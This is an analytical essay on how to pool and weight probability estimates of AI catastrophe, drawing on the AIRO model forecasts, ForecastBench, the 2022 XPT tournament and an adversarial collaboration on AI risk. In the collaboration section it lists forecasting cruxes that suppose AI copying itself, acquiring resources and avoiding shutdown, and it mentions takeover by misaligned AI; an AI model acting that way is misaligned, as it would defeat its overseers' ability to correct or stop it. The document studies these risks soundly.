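Two of the models behind AIRO's September forecasts come from OpenAI and two from Anthropic. All four almost certainly learned from overlapping collections of public text, including the published surveys and threat models. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) explains that each model also chooses its own web searches, reads the results, and submits its probabilities with a short rationale and a list of its key sources. The models can therefore find panels' published forecasts, including LEAP's.

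The models' median estimate for 2050 is three times LEAP's, and even the two Anthropic models' estimates differ widely, so the estimates aren't simply copies of LEAP's. But these differences don't show that the estimates rest on separate evidence, because two people can read the same report and draw different conclusions.

If the correlation between the four models' errors were 0.8, they would count as about 1.2 independent sources under the formula for the effective number of sources. At a correlation of 0.5, they would count as 1.6. The true correlation for questions about catastrophe is unknown, but it is safer to assume a high one. The Forecasting Research Institute sensibly reports one median for the group. It would be a mistake to add the four forecasts to a larger pool as if they came from four more experts.

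Close agreement between models and people is hard to interpret for the same reason. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) used panels of language models in place of human experts. In one comparison, the models' answers were closer to a human panel's than two human panels' answers were to each other. This is encouraging for anyone who needs a quick substitute for a human panel. But if the models did well because they had absorbed experts' published views, combining their forecast with the experts' would count those views twice.

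The institute could test part of this by running AIRO twice, once with normal web access and once with the panels' reports blocked. A large change in the results would show that the models had relied on those reports. No change would be less informative, because the models may have already learned the earlier panels' views in training. Checking how often the models list LEAP among their key sources would take even less work.

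### Does a source add information?

Forecasting benchmarks provide better data on copying, because the outcomes of their questions become known. Half of ForecastBench's questions are about events that people are also forecasting on prediction markets and similar websites. The data for these questions include the market's price from ten days before the forecast is due. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, analysed 527 human and AI entries in August 2026. On the market questions, 442 entries scored significantly worse than the market, and none scored significantly better after correcting for the number of tests.

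The scores compare each forecast with the price on the due date, which was ten days newer and more accurate than the price the forecasters had been shown. Dominus inaccurately describes the result as a loss to the older price. A separate comparison that corrects for the difference gives a similar picture. Of the 273 leaderboard entries, 204 did no better than they would have by submitting the older price unchanged.

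The benchmark's organisers also ran their own models with and without the market price. On a scale where always answering 50% scores 50 and higher is better, the models typically scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. They clearly used the price, but simply copying it would have scored 70.9. Dominus also found that for one of the top 30 entries, 67% of forecasts were within half a percentage point of the market price. This doesn't prove copying, since half of the market questions had prices within five points of 0% or 100%, where forecasters have little room to differ. The superforecasters saw the prices too, and some mentioned them in their reasons. Pooling a model, the superforecasters and the market could therefore count the market three times.

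A source that is less accurate than the market may still contain information that the market price lacks. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a system that runs several language-model agents, each doing its own research. The system forecast 322 prediction-market questions at five dates each. Its Brier score was 0.126, worse than the market's 0.111, but a linear pool of the two with about a third of the weight on the system scored 0.106, better than either alone.

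The test works by finding the weights that would have given the best score on questions with known answers, then checking the pool on answers not used to set the weights. Let A be the new source's average squared error, B the market's, and C the average product of their errors on the same questions. With weight w on the new source, the pool's average squared error is

w²A + (1 − w)²B + 2w(1 − w)C

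Giving the new source a little weight improves the score whenever C is less than B. If the source copies the market exactly, C equals B and pooling doesn't improve the score. The same is true on average if the source copies the market and adds random mistakes, because the mistakes raise A but leave C unchanged. For the AIA Forecaster, the published scores imply that C was about 0.096, below the market's 0.111, so giving the system a little weight would have improved on the market's score even though the system's own score was worse.

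On 76 questions from ForecastBench, by contrast, adding the market to the AIA Forecaster made its forecast slightly worse. The system scored 0.075, the market 0.097, and the combination 0.079. But the system had already seen the market price on these questions, and it scored 0.085 without it. The price did contain useful information, but the system's forecast already reflected it. When a source adds nothing to a pool, the reason may therefore be that another forecast in the pool already uses its information.

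Nobody can yet run this test on AI catastrophe, because it needs many resolved questions, some answered "yes" and some "no". So far, every answer has been "no". Choosing weights to fit those answers would give all the weight to whoever stated the lowest probability, even if that person had no evidence. LEAP's questions about cybercrime losses and government restrictions on AI releases will have answers much sooner. Those answers could show whether a model adds to what the experts know about those subjects, but the model might still add nothing on catastrophe.

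### Grouping estimates before pooling them

Without such a test, an analyst can at least write down the evidence behind each estimate. The table lists this evidence for six of the estimates discussed so far.

| Estimate | Main evidence | Other estimates the forecasters saw or could find |
|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, 2021 | His six-premise argument and studies of AI timelines | Expert opinion on timelines |
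| Bates's survey, 2022 | Readers' opinions on adapted versions of Carlsmith's premises | Probably Carlsmith's |
| Tournament experts, 2022 | Their own knowledge, the background material and team discussions | The seven on the list |
| Superforecasters' review, 2023 | Carlsmith's report and their own knowledge | Carlsmith's |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | Their own knowledge and the survey's scenarios | Earlier published forecasts |
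| AIRO, 2026 | Training text and web searches | Earlier published forecasts, possibly LEAP's |

The next step is to group estimates that share most of their evidence, pool the estimates within each group, and then pool the group results. Carlsmith's estimate, Bates's survey and the superforecasters' review belong together because all three use the same argument, even though their numbers differ widely. AIRO's four models clearly form a group. Whether LEAP belongs with them depends on how much the models relied on panels like it.

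The grouping can change the answer considerably. AIRO's four forecasts for 2050 have an arithmetic mean of 5.25%, and LEAP's median is 2%. Suppose an analyst combines these with an independent threat model that gives 20% (a number invented for this example), using equal-weight linear pools throughout.

| Grouping | Weight on the threat model | Combined estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Six separate sources | 17% | 7.2% |
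| AIRO, LEAP and the threat model as three groups | 33% | 9.1% |
| AIRO and LEAP as one group, the threat model as another | 50% | 11.8% |

The last row shows that giving each group equal weight lets a single poorly supported estimate count as much as a large panel and four models together. A group should get more weight if its evidence is better, or if its members also have substantial evidence of their own. Analysts also have to judge how much shared evidence puts estimates in the same group, and they could choose the groups that produce a preferred answer. Settling the groups before looking at the numbers would reduce that risk, and publishing the result under each plausible grouping would show readers how much it depends on that choice.

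## Track records and the weights they justify

After sorting the estimates into groups, an analyst has to weight each group. Past accuracy is the obvious basis, since forecasters who did well on questions with known answers might also forecast AI catastrophe well. The best test so far is the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), whose participants forecast both events due within two years and the chance of human extinction by 2100.

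### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other threats. According to Murphy and colleagues, superforecasters usually earn the title by finishing a year in the top 2% for accuracy in a tournament run by a US intelligence research agency.

Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, describes the four stages in an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). Participants first made their forecasts alone. They then joined teams made up only of experts or only of superforecasters, and could revise their forecasts after discussion. In the third stage the organisers merged these into mixed teams, and in the fourth each team saw the other teams' forecasts. Participants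 explained their forecasts in writing at every stage, and the organisers paid cash prizes to those whose explanations their teammates found most useful.

The table gives the final medians for 2100, which come from the interview, from the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* and from *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*.

| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
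|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of people die within five years, any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Human extinction, any cause | 1% | 6% |
| AI kills more than 10% of people within five years | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI causes human extinction | 0.38% | 3% |
| Nuclear war causes human extinction | 0.07% | 0.5% |
| Natural causes, such as asteroids, lead to extinction | About 0.004% | 0.004% |

The two groups agreed about natural causes, for which geology and astronomy provide a base rate, but disagreed where they had no such record to start from. Karger takes the agreement as a sign that the experts didn't simply exaggerate every small risk.

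Four months of discussion did little to reduce the disagreement between the experts and the superforecasters. The experts' median estimate of the risk of extinction from AI fell from 6% to 3%, while the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. The gap halved in percentage points but shrank by less than a fifth in log odds, and the superforecasters moved away from the experts. Some of the fall in the experts' median may also reflect which experts stayed. According to a reader of the announcement, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

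Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, conclude that the participants worried about AI and the sceptics did not materially change each other's views. They also found that the most worried participants made extreme forecasts at long range but not at short range, and overestimated how worried others were. The researchers suggest that people look for evidence to confirm their views when nobody will soon be able to prove them wrong. That could explain the worried participants' high numbers, but the sceptics' long-range forecasts can't be tested soon either. If AI progress is exponential, people with very different expectations for 2100 could still agree about the next two years.

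Selection affected both groups. Karger says three superforecasters declined to take part because they thought the experts were wrong and the risks negligible, which may have left a more worried group of superforecasters. The most worried experts may have been too busy working on the risks to join. He therefore objects to assuming that the truth lies between the two medians. Weighting the medians requires that assumption, because any weighted average of 2.13% and 12% falls between them.

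### The first 38 answers

By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares the groups' accuracy in standard deviations, a measure of how widely accuracy varied among participants. The most and least accurate groups were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which was not statistically significant.

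That near tie hides a clear difference on AI. The table shows the probabilities that each group gave to the outcomes that occurred.

| AI outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
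| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated progress in AI and overestimated it in green technology. The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters in both fields, so their forecasts were closer on AI but further off on green technology. For example, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50.

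An analyst who uses the overall record would weight the two groups equally, while one who counts only the AI questions would give the experts more weight. Choosing which past questions to count is another instance of the reference class problem.

Combining forecasts helped much more than picking the best group would have. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecast, a gain more than five times the gap between the best and worst groups. But the median did no better than an algorithm that extended the current trend, and individual forecasters didn't beat one that predicted no change.

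The institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events, which didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. Such questions favor the no-change algorithm, which matched or beat skilled people on the resolved questions. A rule that sets weights by accuracy would therefore give the algorithm a large weight. But it would put the chance of an unprecedented catastrophe at zero, whatever the evidence, and so would any logarithmic pool that included it.

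The institute also found that participants' short-run accuracy was almost uncorrelated with each of their long-run risk estimates. Members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, had put the probability of extinction from AI at 2%, between the superforecasters' and the experts' estimates.

Because the correlation is near zero, the tournament's accuracy scores don't support either a high or a low estimate. Skill and beliefs about risk could still be related, since luck plays a large part in scores on so few questions. If skill explained a quarter of the variation in scores, a true correlation of 0.2 would show up as only 0.1, too small to distinguish from zero with 169 people.

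### Forecasts of AI progress since then

More recent forecasts have mostly erred in the same direction. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and joined the LEAP panel in August 2025, compared his own and other people's predictions with 18 months of progress. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI the most. Experts had also underestimated it, but by less. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected in six months typically took six to 18 months.

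| Measure | Todd's forecast for the end of 2026 | What had happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | 32% | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (hard programming problems) | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% success | 6 hours | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Yearly revenue of leading AI companies | $225 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 for OpenAI and Anthropic |

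Todd gives two reasons for his early mistakes. He treated a rise in a benchmark score from 2% to 4% as a small step, although on a steady exponential trend it is as large as a rise from 10% to 20%. He was also unsure in early 2025 whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he often set his forecasts halfway between the older trend and the faster one, and progress stayed on the faster one.

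Splitting the difference was a reasonable response to that uncertainty. Suppose a score will reach 60% if the fast trend holds and 20% if the slow one returns, and both are equally likely. A forecast of 40% minimises the expected squared error, even though it is certain to miss by 20 points. Many such forecasts would also depend on which trend held, so five misses of this kind are hardly stronger evidence against a forecaster than one. A forecaster could avoid the problem by publishing a probability for each trend, which others could update as results came in.

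Almost everyone underestimated how fast AI would progress in mathematics. According to Todd, a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems. Todd gave a 7% chance of a solution by December 2027, and in the summer of 2026 leading forecasters gave a 5% chance of one in 2026. OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of the prize problems, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026. If the researchers' median reflected a constant yearly hazard, it implied only about a 4% chance of a solution by then. All these forecasts missed the same single event, and even a well-calibrated forecaster's 5% forecasts come true one time in twenty. It is more troubling that the summer forecasters gave about the same chance as the researchers despite having far newer information.

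Other comparisons are more favorable to forecasters. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports on a survey whose median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, almost exactly right. The median was 20 points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, and seven points too high on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software. In an earlier survey, 352 AI researchers gave forecasts for 32 milestones. Six years later, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* concluded that those forecasts had been about right overall. Progress also followed the fast trend during Todd's period, so anyone who always predicted the fastest progress would have ranked near the top.

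AI 2027, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, predicted faster progress than occurred. In the scenario, AI automates all coding and then becomes superintelligent during 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compares the scenario's early predictions with what happened. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who both co-wrote the scenario, estimated in February 2026 that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and in July they raised this to about 75%. A development that the scenario placed a year after publication would take about 18 months at the first pace and 16 at the second.

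The grade depends partly on how the results are weighted. Giving every prediction equal weight, instead of every category, raises February's average to 75%. METR's 80% time horizon was growing at 66% of the pace shown in AI 2027's original graph, but that graph contained an error. The pace was 104% of that in a central trajectory from AI 2027's own model. Revenue ran slightly ahead of the scenario in 2025. Todd considers AI 2027 one of the most accurate forecasts of the period, despite its reputation as an extreme one.

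The AI Futures Project has a good recent record on capabilities, but none of its graded predictions test the 75% chance of catastrophe in its worked example of a takeoff. They concern benchmarks, revenue, computing power and the use of AI agents, and the predicted dates of the scenario's most dangerous events have not yet arrived.

### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems now have their own forecasting records. In July 2026 the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. One from Cassi AI scored better than the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction markets and similar sites. The institute warned that its superforecaster scores dated from 2024 and that it had to extrapolate from them for the comparison.

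Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares improving machines with a fixed human baseline. The superforecasters worked largely alone in July 2024 and barely updated their forecasts, whereas they normally work in teams, which experiments have shown do better. Good Judgment also says that many of the questions are easy to answer from a database, and that the institute hasn't ruled out copying of market prices. The company has an interest in the result because it sells superforecasters' services, but its criticism of the baseline is sound, and the institute has planned a new human round.

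Contests on the website Metaculus avoid the frozen baseline, because professional forecasters and AI systems answer the same new questions. They also avoid a problem that *AI forecasting in 2026* points out in tests on past events, where information about the answer can leak to the system. Good Judgment cited these contests as evidence that people were still far ahead. This was true in the second quarter of 2025, when a team of ten professionals beat the AI team by 20 points per question. By September 2026, *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) had reported a spring gap of 1.25 points. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reported a gap of 0.26 points, well within the range of chance.

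Individual professionals still held the top four places in the summer ranking. In the Metaculus Cup, a separate contest open to everyone, AI agents held five of the top ten places on 20 August, including first. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, De Neufville (2026) thinks language models are now close to the best human forecasters, after writing a year earlier that they couldn't compete. On ordinary questions, an analyst has little reason to prefer a team of top human forecasters to a team of the best AI systems.

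This record supports AIRO's estimates of AI catastrophe less than it might seem to. Most of the leading entries in the contests are specialised systems, which Alexander puts about six months ahead of the general-purpose models AIRO uses. Superforecasters quoted in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* think that AI does better where data are plentiful than where they are sparse. There are no data on AI catastrophes, and both human and AI forecasters have done unusually badly at predicting AI progress.

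### Does skill carry over?

An analyst who gives an estimate of AI catastrophe heavy weight because of the forecaster's good record has to assume that the record reflects skill, that short-range skill carries over to long-range questions, and that skill at forecasting what AI can do carries over to forecasting the harm it causes. Superforecasters' records support the first assumption well. Murphy and colleagues cite research in which superforecasters' accuracy on geopolitical questions persisted over several years, so luck can't explain most of it.

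Much less is known about forecasting accuracy over long horizons. The superforecasters earned their records on questions that resolved within about two years, and a forecast for 2100 looks more than seventy years ahead. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* gives this slow feedback as one reason ordinary forecasting tournaments are a poor fit for the subject. Some of the same skills should still help, such as using base rates and avoiding overconfidence. But a forecast over decades depends more on how institutions respond to a new technology, and accuracy on many two-year forecasts doesn't show who understands that best.

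Forecasters with excellent records also disagree at long range. A reader of *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* contrasted the superforecasters' 2.13% with the 25% given by Samotsvety, a group whose members are known for their forecasting success. Samotsvety's figure was for a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, assuming no earlier AI catastrophe. The two estimates cover different events, but that probably doesn't explain the whole twelvefold gap. Good track records therefore aren't enough to decide which of these two groups to trust.

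The step from capability to harm looks weaker still. In the tournament, the experts' median date for an advanced AI system was 2046 and the superforecasters' was 2060, which is fairly close given how much they disagreed about risk. They differed far more about effects, with the experts giving a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100 and the superforecasters giving 2% to 3%. Todd found that, in the record since, most forecasters underestimated what AI could do but were right that it would have no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

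Karger's account of the later adversarial collaboration on AI risk supports the same conclusion. Worried and sceptical participants both gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in nearly all economically relevant work by 2100. They spent 50 to 100 hours on the subject and looked for questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would change their minds. On average, the answer to the best of these questions would have narrowed the initial gap between the two groups, about 25 percentage points, by only about one point.

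Capability forecasts still have some relevance. The same participants also estimated the probability of a broader set of bad outcomes over the next 1,000 years. The worried group gave 40% and the sceptics 30%. Much of their disagreement about this century was therefore about timing, and people who have repeatedly underestimated how fast AI would develop may also expect its dangers too late.

A calculation shows how much the assumption about carry-over matters. Suppose an analyst gives the tournament's experts and superforecasters equal weights, then multiplies each weight by the probability that group gave to what happened, treating the groups as rival models in a linear pool. The four AI outcomes would favour the experts by 65 to 1 if they were independent, but they largely reflect one surprise, that language models improved faster than expected. Counting them as a single outcome of average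 strength reduces the ratio to 2.8 to 1, which gives the experts 74% of the weight on capability questions.

The table applies these results to the chance that AI kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, using a linear pool of 12% and 2.13%. The left column shows the assumed chance that whichever group understands capabilities better also understands harm better.

| Chance that the better group on capability is better on harm | Pooled risk, four outcomes counted as one | Pooled risk, four independent outcomes |
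|---|---|---|
| 50% (no carry-over) | 7.1% | 7.1% |
| 60% | 7.5% | 8.0% |
| 80% | 8.5% | 9.9% |
| 100% (full carry-over) | 9.4% | 11.8% |

When there is little carry-over, even a very strong record on capabilities hardly changes the estimate. A figure far above 60% would be hard to defend on the evidence from the tournament and the collaboration, so the AI results justify only a small shift towards the experts.

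In a survey after the tournament, the superforecasters said their estimate of extinction from AI would more than quadruple if AGI arrived by 2070, so news that progress is faster than they predicted should raise it. An analyst would do better to ask them for a new estimate than to cut their weight heavily, and doing both would count the same error twice.

Track records are also harder to judge when the probabilities are low. Karger notes that most research on forecasting concerns events with probabilities between 20% and 80%, and that researchers know little about people's accuracy on very rare events. Suppose one forecaster gives 1% to each of a set of unrelated events and another gives 0.1%. If 1% is right, it would take about 210 events for the results to favour the first forecaster by 20 to 1 on average. If 0.1% is right, it would take about 440 to favour the second by as much. Researchers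 could gather results faster by asking about rare events with known rates, such as deaths from bee stings, but skill at recalling or estimating a known rate may not help with AI.

### Why equal weights are hard to beat

Even if skill carried over perfectly, a short record would be a poor guide to the right weights. If two sources make unbiased, independent errors, the best linear pool weights each in inverse proportion to its average squared error. For example, if the second source's average squared error is 50% larger than the first's, the first should get 60% of the weight. But the exact weights have little effect on the pool's accuracy. In this example, the best weights reduce the pool's average squared error by only 4% compared with equal weights.

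An analyst has to estimate the best weights from past questions. Random variation in the record pushes the estimated weights away from the best ones, which adds error to the pooled estimate. The next table gives the approximate number of independent past questions needed before estimated weights do better than equal ones, assuming normally distributed errors.

| How much larger the second source's squared error is | Best weight on the first source | Gain from the best weights over equal weights | Questions needed to break even |
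|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 55% | 0.8% | 119 |
| 50% | 60% | 4% | 23 |
| 100% | 67% | 11% | 7 |

When sources are almost equally accurate, an analyst needs a long track record to tell which deserves more weight, and weighting them differently improves the combined estimate very little. The tournament's groups were very close in overall accuracy, and only 38 questions had resolved, several of which tested the same trend. If the results on every pair of questions had a correlation of 0.05, the 38 questions would count as about 13 independent ones. Adding sources makes the weights harder to estimate, because each source needs its own.

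Track records are more useful when the differences between sources are large. In the summer contest on Metaculus, a team of the ten best AI systems trailed the professionals by 0.26 points per question, while a team of all 274 trailed by 12. The gain from choosing those ten will hold on new questions only to the extent that they stay the best, but a difference this large is unlikely to be all luck. The public's poor scores in the 2022 tournament are similar evidence. An analyst can reasonably use track records to leave out sources that have done badly, then give the rest equal weight unless their evidence differs.

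*What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* describes the Forecasting Research Institute's plan to find the LEAP panellists who were most accurate about AI progress and see what they believe about other topics. The tournament's next large set of answers is due in 2030. One question asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. The experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%. A "yes" would favour the experts by nine to one, while a "no" would favour the superforecasters by only about 1.09 to 1. Sceptics who correctly predict that unlikely events won't happen therefore build up a convincing record very slowly, and a single surprise can outweigh many years of it.

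## A worked combination, and whether to report one number

Analysts who agree on the estimates and weight them equally can still reach very different combined figures. This example uses three estimates of the chance that AI kills at least a tenth of humanity by 2050. LEAP's median expert gave 2%, and AIRO's median was 6%. The third, 20%, is invented to stand in for an estimate from a threat model.

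### Combining three estimates

The linear pool needs only the probabilities, and the other rules need the odds or log odds.

| Source | Probability | Odds | Log odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP | 2% | 0.0204 | −3.89 |
| AIRO | 6% | 0.0638 | −2.75 |
| Threat model (invented) | 20% | 0.25 | −1.39 |

The linear pool is (2% + 6% + 20%)/3, or 9.3%. For the logarithmic pool, the mean of the log odds is −2.68, which corresponds to odds of 0.0688 and a probability of 6.4%. Linear pooling assumes the sources are rival models, while logarithmic pooling assumes they are three readings of much the same evidence.

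AIRO's models can find LEAP's published forecasts, so an analyst might count the two as one source. Their linear pool is 4%, and averaging that with the threat model's 20% gives 12%. In log odds, LEAP and AIRO average −3.32 (3.5%), and averaging that with the threat model's −1.39 gives −2.35, or 8.7%. Both results rise because the threat model's share of the weight has gone from a third to a half, without any new evidence about AI.

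The multiplicative pool also needs a common prior. With a prior of 1%, the prior odds are 1 to 99. LEAP's odds are 2.0 times as high, AIRO's 6.3 times and the threat model's 24.8 times. Together these factors multiply the prior odds by 316, which gives odds of 3.2 to 1, or 76%. With a prior of 10%, the factors are 0.18, 0.57 and 2.25, and the same estimates combine to 2.6%, because LEAP and AIRO now count as evidence against a catastrophe. With a prior of 6.4%, the three factors would cancel out and the result would also be 6.4%.

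| Rule | Three separate sources | LEAP and AIRO as one source |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 9.3% | 12% |
| Logarithmic pool | 6.4% | 8.7% |
| Multiplicative pool, prior of 1% | 76% | 47% |
| Multiplicative pool, prior of 10% | 2.6% | 7.5% |

The last column uses the logarithmic pool of LEAP and AIRO in both multiplicative rows. Grouping lowers the 76% because it stops counting the same favourable evidence twice. With the higher prior, the repeated evidence was unfavourable, so counting it only once raises the 2.6%.

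The 76% figure is the least believable in the table. It requires the three sources to share no evidence, but anyone who builds a threat model has probably read some of what LEAP's experts have read. If the correlation between each pair of sources were 0.5, the three would count as 1.5 independent ones. The combined probability would then be 15% with a prior of 1% and 5% with a prior of 10%. The remaining threefold difference comes entirely from the prior, which none of the sources stated.

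The threat model's estimate matters at least as much as the choice between the two averages. If its estimate were 5%, the linear pool would be 4.3% and the logarithmic pool 3.9%. If it were 50%, they would be 19% and 9.8%. An analyst with an extra week would do better to check the threat model than to deliberate over which average to use.

### Eight weeks of argument

The three estimates in this example differ by a factor of ten. Participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration disagreed by far more. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 people who were sceptical of AI risk and 11 who were worried about it. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the 2022 tournament. The worried participants were AI safety researchers and generalists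 who knew the subject well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended many of the worried group.

The two groups worked together for eight weeks in April and May 2023. They read background material, debated on a forum and met in pairs for video calls, where each person had to summarise the other's position. The median sceptic spent 80 hours and the median worried participant spent 31. The table shows how likely they thought an existential catastrophe from AI was by 2100.

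| Group | Median before | Median after | Range after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worried | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |

Little of even this small convergence came from the debate. Six worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take the risk more seriously after the release of OpenAI's language model GPT-4.

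Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap either, because each side could list most of the other's best arguments. But a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that when the sceptics described the worried group's case, they left out its first argument, that survival requires many things to go right. The sceptics' own first argument was that extinction requires many things to go wrong. So the two groups were starting from opposite defaults, much as Carlsmith and his critics had.

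The participants and organisers proposed about 250 possible cruxes, which are questions that would be settled by 2030 and might change people's minds about 2100. Participants spent about ten minutes on each of the 33 most promising and about an hour on each of four that were developed further. The table shows five of the events in these questions, with each group's median estimates of the chance that the event happens and of the risk of existential catastrophe if it does.

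| Event by 2030 | Worried: chance | Worried: risk if it happens | Sceptics: chance | Sceptics: risk if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 25% | 1% | 1% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 11.5% | 40% | 2% | 0.2% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 6% | 3% | 0.1% |
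| The superforecasters' median for extinction from AI reaches 5% | 30% | 28% | 5% | 1% |
| AI kills large and increasing numbers of people in two separate events | 5% | 17% | 0.25% | 1.3% |

For each group, the most informative of these questions was whether people it already trusted would change their minds. The worried group's median would fall to 6% if the alignment researchers halved their estimates, while the sceptics' would stay at 0.1%. Some much-discussed questions, such as whether AI would speed up US economic growth, made no difference to the median person in either group. Progress in mathematics made little difference either. The sceptics' median was 0.12% if AI solved new mathematical problems and 0.10% if it didn't. The AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026 would therefore probably not have brought the groups' estimates together.

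The question that would narrow the gap most was whether evaluators would find that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate it with a sceptic they call Blake, who put the risk at 0.2%, and a worried participant they call Yael, who put it at 22.9%.

| Outcome | Blake's risk | Yael's risk | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the answer | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
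| Evaluators find the abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Evaluators don't find them | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

Blake gave the finding a 15% chance and Yael gave it 31.5%. The logarithmic pool of these is 22%. Weighting the gaps with and without the finding by that chance gives an expected gap of 21.7 points, one point less than before. Rosenberg and colleagues, using a measure based on logarithmic scores, put the reduction at 1.2 points, about 5% of the gap. In log odds, the expected gap between Blake and Yael shrinks by less than 2%. Nearly all the convergence comes from the case in which evaluators find nothing and Yael's risk estimate falls slightly.

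A low estimate also limits how much chance its holder can give to a large increase. Someone at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of rising to 1%, because 10% of 1% already accounts for the whole 0.1%. But the participants considered each question separately and weren't asked about combinations. Several surprising events together might shift their estimates much further.

Rosenberg and colleagues trace much of the remaining disagreement to broader outlooks. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from the many species that died out after a more intelligent one arrived. The median worried participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic expected this in 2450.

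### A number that neither camp holds

The linear pool of the two final medians, 20% and 0.12%, is 10.1%, which is half the worried median and five times the highest sceptical estimate. The logarithmic pool is 1.7%, which is lower than any worried participant's estimate and 14 times the sceptics' median. Neither result is a typical estimate for either camp.

Equal weights are no better justified than other weights. The organisers chose eleven people from each end of the debate because they disagreed, so the group sizes don't show how many informed people hold each view.

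The linear pool can still be a reasonable opinion for someone who thinks each camp is equally likely to be right. That person's 10.1% differs from the 10.1% of a forecaster who studied the question and settled on that number. Someone undecided between the camps should expect to move towards 20% or close to zero on learning which camp understands AI better, so finding out would be very valuable. A report that gives only the pooled figure omits this difference.

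The choice of event also affects how much averaging distorts the result. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the worried group's median was 32% and the sceptics' was 1%. That is a 32-fold gap, compared with 167-fold for existential catastrophe, and the linear pool is 2.6 times the logarithmic one instead of six times.

### Are the probabilities too unreliable for policy?

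Some critics would publish no number. In *The problem with P(doom)*, Harford (2026) jokes that anyone who finds it hard to keep all the considerations in mind can just make up a number. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out a full argument in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*.

Their first premise is that a government that restricts people's freedom, for example by limiting the open release of AI models, has to justify the restriction to the people it burdens. If the justification is a probability, the forecaster must be able to explain it. The second premise is that a forecaster can convince a sceptic only by pointing to past cases, a well-founded theory or a record of good judgement. The remaining premises are that each of these fails for forecasts of human extinction caused by AI.

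Narayanan and Kapoor accept that how well any reference class fits is a matter of degree. They suggest that an estimate of a driver's accident risk might vary by 20% depending on the data an insurer uses, which is still good enough to set a price. But they think that extinct animals, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents provide no evidence about whether people could build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Freitas-Groff's priors largely support this view, since they range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, which is far too wide a range to base a policy on.

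Their example of a usable theory is asteroid impact. Astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear tests help them calculate how big an asteroid must be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture. AI has no equivalent; a threat model such as Carlsmith's supplies the steps of an argument, but the probability of each step is still a judgement.

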